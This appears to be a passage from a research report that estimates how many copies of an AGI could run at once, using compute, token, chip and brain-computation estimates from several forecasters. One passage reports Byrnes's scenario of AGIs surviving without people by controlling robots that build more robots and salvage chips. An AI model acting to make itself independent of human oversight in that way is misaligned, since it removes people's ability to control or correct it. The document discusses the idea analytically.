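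The population shrinks only if the copies do this extra thinking while they work. Ord and *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, both distinguish this from inference that a developer uses during training. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, used inference in this second way. Its base model evaluated positions without searching ahead. In training, the program combined that model with a search through possible moves, which called the model thousands of times and played much better. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the search's results, and repeated the process with the improved model. Each new model was nearly as good as the old one with search, but needed far less computation per move.

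If this worked for professional tasks in general, a developer whose first AGI was expensive to run could soon make its copies cheaper. But the developer would need a way to recognise good work, which is harder in most professions than scoring a game of Go.

So far, developers seem to have relied heavily on longer thinking. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord attributes most of the recent gains in reasoning to using much more compute each time a model runs.

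### What a completed task costs

Token counts are hard to compare between models, because a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. Cost in dollars is often a better measure. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 could debug a program for $1 to $10, while a software engineer would take an hour and be paid $50 to $100.

The cost of using AI to do an hour's worth of human work may be rising as models take on harder tasks. In the seven years over which METR has tracked the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, models grew about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord finds moderate evidence that the hourly cost has grown too.

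Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached the opposite conclusion in a reply. It calculated the ratio of the AI's cost to a person's cost for the same task. It also measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. The cost ratio at the time horizon did not increase from one frontier model to the next. Among the tasks that models completed, longer ones did not have higher ratios than shorter ones. Even when the analysis capped the AI's cost at 1/32 of a person's, the time horizon doubled about every three months.

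Redwood Research's ratio is the more useful measure for estimating populations because it already compares the AI's work with human work. If it stays constant, an AI workforce with a given budget will not shrink as tasks get longer. However, the data come from software tasks, and the first AGI will have to do work that today's models cannot do at any cost. Token prices have also been falling, so the number of tokens used per hour of human work could be rising even if the ratio in dollars is constant.

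Some companies already let an employee's AI use cost a large fraction of the employee's pay. Epoch AI cites reports that some of Apple's software engineers are allowed to spend up to $300 per day on tokens. For an engineer paid $50 to $100 per hour, that is 38% to 75% of daily pay, though the $300 is a limit rather than an average.

Prices can also be a poor guide to how many copies the developer could run. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5 imply that one H100-equivalent produces about 460 tokens per second. At $10 per million output tokens, an hour's output would sell for about $16, while Erdil assumes that an H100 costs $2 per hour. OpenAI could then run about eight times as many workers as a customer could hire for the same money, unless the chips produce fewer tokens than those figures imply, perhaps because reading prompts takes much of their time. In that case, Epoch AI's number of digital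 workers is too high.

### What the world's chips could produce

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens per second Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce. About 3.4 million of these chips, in 48,000 racks, had been sold by the end of 2025, and they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI assumed that all of them ran Kimi K2.6 and gave each user at least 35 tokens per second. Its inference model, which it had corrected against SemiAnalysis's tests, gave a total of between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second, depending on the length of the prompts.

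The next table converts those outputs into human-equivalents. These are original calculations based on Epoch AI's three figures for the tokens in a workday.

| Prompt length (1,000-token replies) | Output tokens per second | Human-equivalents at 240,000 tokens per workday | At 800,000 | At 8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 7.2 billion | 2.2 billion | 220 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 2.2 billion | 650 million | 65 million |
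| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 180 million | 54 million | 5.4 million |

The highest figure is more than 1,300 times the lowest, for the same model on the same chips. Agents tend to fall towards the bottom right, since they work with long contexts and use many tokens per task. The last row is probably too low for them, because Epoch AI treats each request as a single exchange with a new prompt, while an agent that works for hours can keep its cache and process only what has changed. GPT-5's tokens per task are a reasonable guess for Kimi K2.6, since the two models are about equally capable according to Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, but neither is an AGI.

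Actual use was well below the maximum for short prompts. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research group Exponential View that all providers processed about 5 billion tokens per second, including input. Google processed 1.2 billion per second, which would include about 130 million output tokens if there were eight input tokens for each output token. But token use had been growing about tenfold per year, while Epoch AI expects the capacity to run a fixed model to grow 3.4-fold. If both trends continued, customers would already be using most of the chips when AGI arrived, and its copies would have to replace some of that work before they could add to it.

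### Forecasts for 2027 and 2030

AI 2027 forecasts how many copies of its fictional leading company's models will work on AI research at once, using the 6% of the company's computing power set aside for them. The forecast is a compromise between running more copies and running each copy faster. The last column, calculated for this report, shows the arithmetic these copies would need as a share of the chips' rated speed. The calculation rests on the generous assumption that the chips work with 4-bit numbers at twice their 8-bit speed.

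| Quarter of 2027 | H100-equivalents | Copies | Tokens per second per copy | Parameters | Share of rated 4-bit speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400,000 | 300,000 | 230 | 10 trillion | 86% |
| Second | 600,000 | 400,000 | 290 | 10 trillion | 97% |
| Third | 800,000 | 500,000 | 360 | 5 trillion | 56% |
| Fourth | 1 million | 600,000 | 430 | 2 trillion | 26% |

The forecast's summary gives a higher figure for the end of the year, about a million copies at 50 times human speed.

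AI 2027's counts for the first half of 2027 look too high for a dense model, because they are based on memory bandwidth and leave out the time the arithmetic takes. Running the 300,000 copies forecast for the first quarter at the forecast speed would require 86% of the chips' rated arithmetic speed, and no service comes close to that. At 30%, about what Epoch AI's corrected model predicts for a GB200 rack, the same chips would run about 100,000 copies. The forecast states model size in "dense-equivalent" parameters, so a mixture of experts with fewer active parameters could avoid the problem.

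The number of human workers the first quarter's copies could match depends on how much work a token represents. Together, the copies write 69 million tokens per second, or 6 trillion per day. That equals the work of 25 million people if tokens are converted at the pace of human thought, but only 2.2 million if a workday takes 2.7 million tokens, as Epoch AI's median implies.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of AI 2027's lead authors, moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI 2027 places a similar milestone in early 2027. If the leading company's computing power kept growing 3.4-fold per year, as the forecast assumes, it would have about five times as much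 in mid-2028 as in early 2027, and could start with about five times as many copies of the same model.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. The number in use depended on how much work staff gave them, and the count excludes other platforms and all of Anthropic's customers. If every agent wrote 40 tokens per second continuously, they would produce about 100 billion tokens per day, around half a percent of what Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI a year earlier. Anthropic's hardware could therefore probably run far more agents, even though each one also needs computing power to read its input.

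Stewart Hunter and Taylor's Method 4 estimates the number of copies in 2030 from the output of a single chip. They start with an estimate that GPT-4 produces 256 tokens per second on an H100, which allows for limited memory bandwidth. Following Chinchilla scaling, they expect a model trained in 2030 with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute to have 100 times its parameters, and they assume it will run at a hundredth of the speed, or 2.56 tokens per second per chip. Epoch AI projects that a leading company might have 102 million H100-equivalents by then, which would produce 261 million tokens per second. That is enough for 20 million copies at Davidson's human rate of 10 words per second, or 225 million at human typing speed. If future chips achieve 50% of their theoretical maximum instead of 15%, the range becomes 65 million to 750 million.

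Method 4 assigns every chip to running copies, so its range would halve if the company kept half its hardware for training. The size of the model matters far more. The company's 102 million chips in 2030 would produce only slightly more tokens than Epoch AI estimates OpenAI produced in 2025 with 480,000 chips, because the larger model would need much more computation per token. If an AGI could produce 460 tokens per second per chip, like GPT-5, the same hardware would support about 3.5 billion copies at Davidson's rate instead of 20 million.

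## Counting copies from the computing power of the brain

Counts based on training runs or tokens use figures from language models, which still cannot do everything a professional can. Because the human brain can do this work, some forecasters assume that a copy would need as much computing power as the brain. This method needs no assumptions about parameters, tokens or context lengths, and in principle it applies to any kind of AGI. But the brain does not work in FLOP, so forecasters have to estimate how much arithmetic a computer would need to do the same work.

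Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives a widely used estimate. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts. They disagreed with one another, and he suspects that his way of finding them favoured people with lower estimates.

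Carlsmith estimates how much computing power would be enough, not the minimum needed. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge by studying an existing one. Counting its bricks shows how many would be enough, but a better design might use far fewer. Stewart Hunter and Taylor describe 10^15 FLOP/s as the amount of processing the brain does, a claim Carlsmith deliberately avoided.

### Counting signals between neurons

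Carlsmith considered four methods and gave most weight to the one he calls mechanistic, which estimates the arithmetic needed to model the brain's own machinery. Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which affect other neurons through connections called synapses. Carlsmith reasons that whatever happens inside a cell matters to the brain's performance only if it changes the signals that the cell sends. A computer model therefore has to reproduce the signals but can leave out most of the chemistry. His main calculation is:

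- Synapses in the brain: 10^14 to 10^15
- Spikes arriving at each synapse: 0.1 to 1 per second
- Spikes through synapses: 10^13 to 10^15 per second
- Arithmetic per spike: 1 to 100 FLOP
- Total: 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The low figure of 1 FLOP is based on modeling a spike as a single addition, which raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. The high figure covers a published estimate of 40 FLOP for modeling how this effect changes over about 20 milliseconds, with some margin for whatever else the simple model leaves out.

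Many earlier estimates assumed about 100 spikes per second per neuron. Carlsmith uses a much lower rate because spikes take energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons averaged 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

The model must also compute when each neuron fires. Standard models of a neuron take between 100 and a million FLOP/s, so 10^11 neurons need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Learning adds at most a similar amount. Since these figures are rough, Carlsmith keeps the range of 10^13 to 10^17 for the total. He expects the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, to add little, mainly because computational neuroscientists generally treat them as secondary.

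The range could still be too low. It includes arithmetic only when a spike arrives, and a simulation that updated every synapse every millisecond would need at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Single neurons may also be more complicated than the standard models. Carlsmith cites a 2020 study in which researchers trained a neural network to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron. The network needed about 10^10 FLOP/s, which would mean 10^21 FLOP/s for a whole brain. Carlsmith still finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger overall.

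### Cross-checks from vision, energy and communication

The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scales up the computation required to the whole brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the retina would take 10^9 calculations per second. Carlsmith finds that the whole brain is between 1,000 and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so Moravec's figure implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain. Recent neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells use much more computation and imply higher totals, but they may use far more than the task requires.

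A similar estimate starts from EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It needs 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the ten images per second that people can recognise. Suppose that fully matching human performance would take 100 times as much computing power, and that the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex. The whole visual cortex would then need 10^14 FLOP/s. The visual cortex contains 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls the 100 and the 1% "very made-up", so the agreement with his main estimate supports it only weakly.

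The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit of information. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so even an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do no more than about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 10^21 with 8-bit numbers. Matching the brain could require more than this, because the brain's operations need not resemble FLOP, but several experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that it requires far less.

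The fourth method estimates the brain's computing power from how fast it moves information. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated the brain's communication capacity and assumed that the brain has the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as existing computers. This gave about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith reports this estimate but did not check it.

### From one brain to a population

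Stewart Hunter and Taylor's Method 3 divides the speed of a training cluster by 10^15 FLOP/s. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP that lasts 100 days needs a cluster that performs 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s, so the cluster could run 23 million copies. Each copy would work at human speed around the clock, so correcting for working hours triples the count to 69 million human-equivalents.

The result is close to the 28 million copies that Chinchilla scaling gives for the same run, but this is a coincidence. The scaling rule implies a model with 41 trillion parameters, which happens to need nearly 10^15 FLOP/s to write 10 tokens per second.

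Method 3 also combines two kinds of AI. It assumes a system that takes as much computing power to run as a brain but needs millions of copy-years of training, as a language model does, rather than the 20 or so a person needs.

### Byrnes's lower estimate

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's calculation and arrives at 10^14 FLOP/s, which he considers a very conservative upper bound. He changes three of the inputs:

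- Synapses: 10^14, because the higher figure of 10^15 credits all neurons with as many synapses as the large pyramidal cells of the cortex have
- Firing rate: closer to 0.1 than to 1 spike per second, because the neurons that fire fastest are small and have fewer synapses
- Arithmetic per spike: 1 FLOP, partly because a plausible account of what synapses do in cortical neurons reduces to simple logical operations

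Multiplying these gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and he allows up to ten times as much.

The evidence for the first two changes is fairly good. Carlsmith cites an AI Impacts estimate of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses, and Lennie's best estimate for the cortex was 0.16 spikes per second. Multiplying these gives about 4 × 10^13 spikes through synapses per second, or 4 × 10^13 to 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s if each spike takes 1 to 100 FLOP. Most of the remaining disagreement is therefore about how much computation a synapse does per spike, which neuroscientists have not settled.

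Byrnes thinks the true requirement could be lower still, perhaps by a factor of 100, because an AGI could use the brain's learning algorithms without simulating neurons. He compares this to a laptop multiplying two numbers, which takes far less work when done directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator. In December 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 whose processor ran at about 3 MHz. A near-perfect emulator ran poorly on a 3 GHz computer, but rougher emulators had run the same games on 25 MHz computers in the 1990s.

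He does not justify the factor of 100. If it is right, a copy would need at most about 10^12 FLOP/s, which is no more than GPT-5 uses to write 10 tokens per second.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected AGI to need far more computing power. When Byrnes wrote in January 2023, the median of 108 forecasts was that a human-level AGI would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after AGI was first demonstrated. He suggests they may have assumed little progress in algorithms, or that a scaled-up language model could pass Metaculus's test by brute force. His own standard is a system that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, three years after the method becomes widely known.

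The next table divides Method 3's cluster by each of these figures.

| FLOP/s per copy | Source of the figure | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Bottom of Carlsmith's main range | 2.3 billion |
| 10^14 | Byrnes's upper bound | 230 million |
| 10^15 | More likely than not enough, according to Carlsmith | 23 million |
| 10^17 | Top of Carlsmith's main range | 230,000 |
| 3 × 10^17 | Metaculus median in January 2023 | 77,000 |
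| 10^21 | Under 10% chance of needing more, according to Carlsmith | 23 |

More recent opinions fall in the middle of the table. In late 2024, a commenter on Stewart Hunter and Taylor's post also favoured about 10^15 FLOP/s and thought the answer was below 5 × 10^15. The commenter had spent a few months on the question and used different sources from Carlsmith's. Byrnes replied to the same post that 10^14 was a better guess.

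### How much memory a copy needs

Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory and can read it fast enough, and he warns against using his figures to conclude that a particular machine could match a brain. Byrnes does make a claim about a particular machine, giving a 75% chance that a gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 card, which performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, could run a human-level AGI at human speed. The AGI's knowledge would also have to fit in the PC's memory.

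Byrnes originally estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 GB, far less than one bit per synapse. He guessed that GPT-3, compressed to 100 GB, holds 100 times as much knowledge of language and facts as any person. A person would then need 1 GB for that knowledge, which he thinks takes up at least a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold at most 10 GB. As a check, a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 GB.

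In June 2024 he raised the limit to 100 GB because of people with extraordinary memories. One of them, Kim Peek, reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text of those books might compress to about 3 GB, but Peek also learned phone books, which are harder to compress.

The RTX 4090 reads about 1 TB per second from its memory, so it could read 10 GB of knowledge 100 times per second. At 100 GB the rate falls to 10 times per second, which is still enough for a dense language model to write 10 tokens per second. But the card has only 24 GB of memory, so holding 100 GB would take five cards, unless the PC kept most of the knowledge in its slower ordinary memory.

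Byrnes thinks this could work because people seem to use only a little of what they know at any moment. For example, someone may not notice that a painting resembles an old drawing until a friend mentions the drawing. If the brain searched its whole memory for every thought, people wouldn't need such reminders.

However, a system that learns may need more space than its knowledge takes up. Byrnes accepted this in 2024, and now suspects that the brain tracks a huge number of possible ideas about the world, most of them wrong, in case evidence for one accumulates. He expects this to matter less than 1% of the time while an AGI is working, but an AGI that learned on the job would still have to store those ideas.

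The amount of memory affects the size of the population most if each copy has its own. The table shows how many such copies one H100 could run if each needed 10^14 FLOP/s and read its entire memory ten times per second. The figures are original calculations from the chip's specifications, and the tightest limit in each row determines the number of copies. The last row assumes one byte for each of 10^14 synapses.

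| Memory per copy | Copies that fit in memory | Copies the bandwidth allows | Copies the arithmetic allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB | 8 | 34 | 20 |
| 100 GB | 0.8 | 3.4 | 20 |
| 100 TB | 0.0008 | 0.003 | 20 |

In every row, memory limits the number of copies more than computing power does. If each copy needs 100 GB, the chips can hold only 1/25 as many copies as a count based on FLOP/s alone would suggest. At 100 TB, one copy would occupy 1,250 H100s.

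### Cannell's objection

Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, thinks that an AGI would need about 1,000 GPUs (graphics processors) for their memory rather than their arithmetic. He accepts that the brain may hold far less than 100 TB of information, but argues in a comment on Byrnes's post that a circuit designed to save computation has to be much larger than the information it holds. A large, sparse network can run only the parts relevant to each answer, while a compact one uses all of its parameters every time. Compressing the brain's knowledge to 10 GB would therefore increase the arithmetic needed.

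Byrnes replies that if the brain used so many synapses to save arithmetic, it should get more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does. By his estimate, GPT-3 needs 3 × 10^11 FLOP to process a token and learn from it. If the whole cortex runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of it would use 3 × 10^12 FLOP in the 0.3 seconds a thought might take. On these numbers, GPT-3 is ten times as efficient as the brain.

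His figure for GPT-3 looks too low. At 6 FLOP per parameter, processing a token and learning from it takes about 10^12 FLOP, which reduces the advantage to a factor of three. Cannell concludes that, given the uncertainty, the brain and GPT-3 use roughly the same amount of computation. He adds that the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth as much data, which he attributes to its larger network. Byrnes thinks people learn efficiently mainly because their learning algorithms are different, though he lowered his probabilities slightly after Cannell's criticism.

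Cannell also objects that GPUs are badly suited to the arithmetic in Carlsmith's calculation. If each synapse receives one spike per second, only about one in 1,000 is active in any millisecond. A GPU is fast at multiplying large blocks of numbers stored together in memory, so it can handle this pattern in two ways, both inefficient.

One approach is to process every connection, active or not. Cortical neurons connect to only a small share of their neighbours, so a grid of all possible connections has at least ten times as many entries as there are synapses, and nearly all of them are zero. Cannell calculates that updating 10^15 entries 100 times per second takes 10^17 FLOP/s, although only 10^14 FLOP/s of that is useful work.

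The other is to fetch only the synapses that receive spikes. The chip then reads about one byte for each operation, although an H100 can do about 600 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. The H100 would therefore run at less than 0.2% of its rated speed, and a copy that needed 10^14 FLOP/s would take 30 H100s, or 100 RTX 4090s by Cannell's estimate. Fetching scattered bytes is also slower than reading them in order, so a copy would need more chips than this. Carlsmith regards this kind of waste as an engineering problem that new chips could solve. Some designers are working on chips that skip zeros or that, like the brain, store each weight where the arithmetic happens.

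Sharing one network among many copies would spread the cost. Cannell expects that 1,000 GPUs, once they held a brain-sized network, could run about 1,000 instances of the same mind. His objection would then imply a larger minimum population but not a higher average cost per copy. That holds only if each copy needs no more arithmetic than one GPU can provide. If each copy needed the 10^17 FLOP/s he gives for processing every connection, 1,000 H100s running at their full rated speed could support only about 20 copies. And if the copies learned separately, each would need its own 1,000 GPUs.

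### Software as efficient as the brain's

All these counts assume that developers find software at least as efficient as the brain's. They already have for some tasks. Byrnes quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's observation that a computer needs much less computing power than an insect's brain to play chess far better than a person. Christiano thought it conceivable that a system no smarter than a crow, but designed for science and engineering, could outperform people at both. But Carlsmith reports that Christiano also expected the brain's methods for some other tasks to be close to the most efficient possible and to use most of its capacity. An AGI has to do those tasks too, so they could determine how much hardware each copy needs.

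GPT-5 already does some software work with less computation than Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. On METR's hour-long software tasks, it writes roughly 28 to 280 tokens for each second that a person would spend. Given Epoch AI's estimate of the model's size, that comes to between 3 × 10^12 and 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s per human-equivalent. This comparison cannot show how much computing power AGI will need, because it leaves out the work GPT-5 cannot do.

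Byrnes mainly doubts his own estimate because researchers may miss an important principle of how the brain works and make up for it with scale. The resulting AGI could need thousands of times as much computation as he estimated, and researchers might still not have found the principle several years later. If the first AGI needed 1,000 times as much computation as Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, Method 3's cluster would run 23,000 copies instead of 23 million.

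## If AGI is not a language model

Most forecasters expect developers to reach AGI by scaling up and extending today's language models. The cost of running a copy would then depend on active parameters, caches and tokens per task. Byrnes instead expects brain-like AGI, which would take so little computing power to train that even a small group could build it. Existing chips could then run a large population of copies almost immediately. Other routes to AGI, such as simulating a brain in detail, could need so much computing power that the largest cluster would struggle to run one copy.

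### Byrnes's case for a different algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that language models will never become AGI, even with images, reinforcement learning and tools. His test is whether a group of AIs could found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. Groups of people have done this, so some algorithm can too. He thinks current models can do parts of such a project but need people to set tasks and keep it on track.

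Byrnes's evidence that a better algorithm exists is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He describes it as a fairly uniform learning algorithm, with about 100 million repeating units, that starts from random settings. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this design invented farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but nobody has turned one into a program with comparable abilities. He concludes that there is a fairly simple way of learning that researchers have not yet found.

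The cortex shows that some algorithm can do all this, but it doesn't rule out language models doing it in a different way. Byrnes says he believes they can't, but that he won't argue for this in the essay.

He guesses that one consumer graphics card could run a brain-like AGI at human speed, which is in line with his figure of 10^14 FLOP/s for the brain. He guesses that one card could also train it from scratch, using a thousandth of the computing power that went into language models in 2022. He takes GPT-4's training run as 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so that would be about 2 × 10^22. A single card might take many months, so he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. The arithmetic is roughly right, since ten H100s would take 12 days at full rated speed, or 39 days at 30% of it.

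### What cheap training does to the count

Byrnes's AGI would take little compute to train, but not especially little to run. The company in the round-number example had 10^20 FLOP/s available for copies, enough to run 50 million copies of a language model with 100 billion active parameters but only 1 million copies of Byrnes's AGI at 10^14 FLOP/s each. Correcting for skill could close this gap, because GPT-5 needs between 3 × 10^12 and 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s to match one person on hour-long software tasks.

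Byrnes estimates a large population because he counts far more hardware than one developer owns. He thinks that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such an AGI once the method was known, and that there will be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies. If each copy needs 10^14 FLOP/s, an H100 running at its full rated speed supports 20 copies, so 100 million copies need 5 million H100s, which is fewer than the world already has.

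Memory is the weak point in the estimate of "hundreds of millions" of copies. If each copy learns separately and holds 10 GB of private knowledge, eight copies fit on an H100, and 100 million copies need 12.5 million H100s. At 100 GB per copy, the limit Byrnes adopted in 2024, they need 125 million. He could reply that consumer graphics cards add to the supply and that most of a mind's knowledge could stay in slower, cheaper memory. But the estimate depends on at least one of those being true, or on the copies sharing most of what they know.

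The number matters to Byrnes partly because he asks whether AGIs could survive without people. He imagines one AGI on a chip with a solar panel and a remotely controlled robot. The robot builds more robots from scrap and salvages more chips for them. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he concedes that this would not work if controlling each robot takes 10,000 high-end GPUs.

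### The first AGI and the mature one

The cost estimates differ partly because they are for different times. Byrnes's estimate is for three years after the method becomes widely known, the Metaculus median is for five years after the first demonstration, and Carlsmith assumes that someone already has the right software. None of these estimates is for the first AGI, which could cost far more to run.

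In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says he expects developers to have a weaker version of any new algorithm before the full one, to combine it with language models, and to get it working first at a very large scale. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Such a system might need 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts. Reducing that to the brain's level would take time, and meanwhile the supply of chips could slow progress.

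Greenblatt's factor of 1,000 applies to learning, and its effect on the AI population depends on whether the system is also inefficient to run. A cluster that trained a human-like learner in 100 days could run 73 copies of it. If the system learned 1,000 times less efficiently but needed no more compute to run, the cluster would have to be 1,000 times larger to train it in the same time, and could then run 73,000 copies. If running each copy also took 1,000 times as much compute, the larger cluster could run only 73. In that case, the company in the round-number example could run 1,000 copies instead of 1 million.

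Another commenter supports Greenblatt by arguing that evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm might consist of, say, 20 separate innovations. A developer that had found only some of them might have an AGI that was extremely expensive to run. A third commenter objects that researchers who copy the brain may not find the pieces in the order they evolved in. By analogy, someone who takes apart a modern steam engine and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

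Byrnes gives several reasons to expect an efficient AGI from early on:

- He expects brain-like AI to do nothing impressive that language models can't do until it is nearly complete. From then on, he thinks superintelligence is at most 30 person-years of research and about two years away. Researchers would do most of the work on efficiency before that, while few people were paying attention, because nobody wants to wait a year for a training run that a few months of programming could shorten.
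- Researchers try many more ideas on small clusters than on giant ones. A start-up or university group that found the algorithm might bring it to human level on the chips it already had, since attracting the money for a huge cluster would take extra work.
- In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he argues that machine-learning researchers tend to get close to the best possible efficiency quickly once they know what they are trying to do. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm of language models, apart from the transformer itself, have saved less than a factor of ten since 2018. Brain-like AGI would also need less data and shorter training runs, so researchers could test changes faster.

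Byrnes calls the comparison with language models fairly weak evidence and says he is not an expert on them. By his own figures, AGI could also be expensive to run at first, because he thinks tuning a program to its hardware can make it perhaps 20 times faster if the first version was slapdash. At that speedup, a developer that switched on its AGI before doing this work would have a twentieth of the population it could have later.

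Greenblatt's view seems more likely to be right about the first AGI. If an algorithm works at 10^17 FLOP/s per copy before anyone knows how to run it at 10^14, a company with a million H100s can use it immediately, while a group with ten cannot run even one copy at human speed. Companies that own large clusters have little reason to wait for a more efficient version. Byrnes would be right about the first AGI only if finding the algorithm were hard and making it efficient were easy. Greenblatt gives a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100-equivalents takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group builds powerful AI. He adds that he might change this estimate after further thought.

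Greenblatt's argument does not conflict with Byrnes's estimate of the cost after several years, because even in Greenblatt's account, someone eventually trains a superintelligence on a gaming card. A forecaster could therefore accept both an initial AI population in the thousands and a much larger one on the same chips a few years later.

### Language models inside a larger system

Several commenters on Stewart Hunter and Taylor's post expect something between a plain language model and a new kind of algorithm. One predicts that the first AGIs will consist of several language models in a larger program that learns by reinforcement from simulators, people and the physical world. Since the language models would still do most of the computation, their costs would remain a fair guide to the cost of running an AGI. A system that ran five of them continuously would cost about as much as five copies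 of a single model, so the population would be a fifth as large.

Another commenter thinks the first transformative AI will need every known technique for spending more computation, both in training and in use, so a company might be able to run only a few copies. The first commenter agrees that this could be true of the first instance but expects the shortage to last only hours or days, because the system could find ways to make itself cheaper to run. In a further reply, a commenter doubts this because the field already has brilliant researchers and they do not produce such savings in days.

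A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* who has modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, has the same idea. The commenter thinks the cortex, much like a transformer, builds a model that predicts the world. On this view, language models lack the brain's deeper structures, and AGI will be a language model with some additions. Cannell supports part of this view with brain-imaging studies, which found that language models and the brain's language areas compute similar things. He thinks both learn by prediction.

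Byrnes doubts that such studies reveal how the brain learns. He imagines scientists who know only one simple type of neural network and compare it with the visual cortex. They would find similar features in similar layers and might conclude that the two were the same, even if the cortex was a different network that learned from far less data. He also doubts that adding counterparts of the brain's deeper structures to a language model would help much, because machine-learning researchers already know of methods like the ones those structures use.

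Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagree about whether imitating human text would help an early brain-like system. Greenblatt thinks developers could train the system on huge amounts of text to make it useful sooner. Byrnes thinks this would hinder it, because a person who hears something puzzling asks what it means, while a language model learns to repeat it in similar situations. If Greenblatt is right, the first brain-like systems might need training runs as large as today's, and the clusters used to train them could run many copies.

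The estimated AI population depends more on what developers add to the language model than on whether the result is still a language model. Planning software or a separate memory for notes might add little to the cost of running a copy. But if each copy learns by changing all its weights, output per chip could fall as much as 300-fold at short contexts, even though the underlying network is the same.

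### How new a new paradigm must be

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) treats the history of AI as a family tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, deep learning from about 2010, the transformer from 2017, and models that reason at length from 2024. Alexander asks how far back AGI would branch off from the line leading to today's models if it needs a "new paradigm".

How we estimate costs also depends on how much AGI shares with today's models. If AGI descends from the transformer, the usual calculations with active parameters and caches still apply. If it shares only deep learning, it would probably run well on existing GPUs, but token counts and cache sizes might be irrelevant. If it shares only the idea of a neural network, existing GPUs might suit it badly too. Alexander thinks that AGI will probably use deep learning. He reports that Yann LeCun, a leading critic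 of language models, thinks the first AGIs may use it too.

To estimate when the next big advance will come, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In its simplest form:

> chance of waiting more than x further years = t ÷ (t + x), where t is the number of years since the last such advance

The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 50% chance of an equally large advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 16 years ago, the chance is 25% within about five years. Byrnes guesses that the next paradigm will arrive in 5 to 25 years. The rule is crude because it uses one past interval to predict the next. Another advance of the same size also might not produce AGI.

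It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, and Alexander attributes most of that time to scaling up. Developers now have the clusters, so he thinks a company willing to bet on a new algorithm in 2030 could quickly train models the size of a human brain. The chips bought for language models would then determine how many copies of the new AGI could run at first. Alexander also expects companies to try alternatives to language models only when scaling stops working. In that case, a large company would probably be the first to scale a new paradigm, as Greenblatt expects, rather than a university group.

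### How far language models have come

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that language models have made no progress on six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability.

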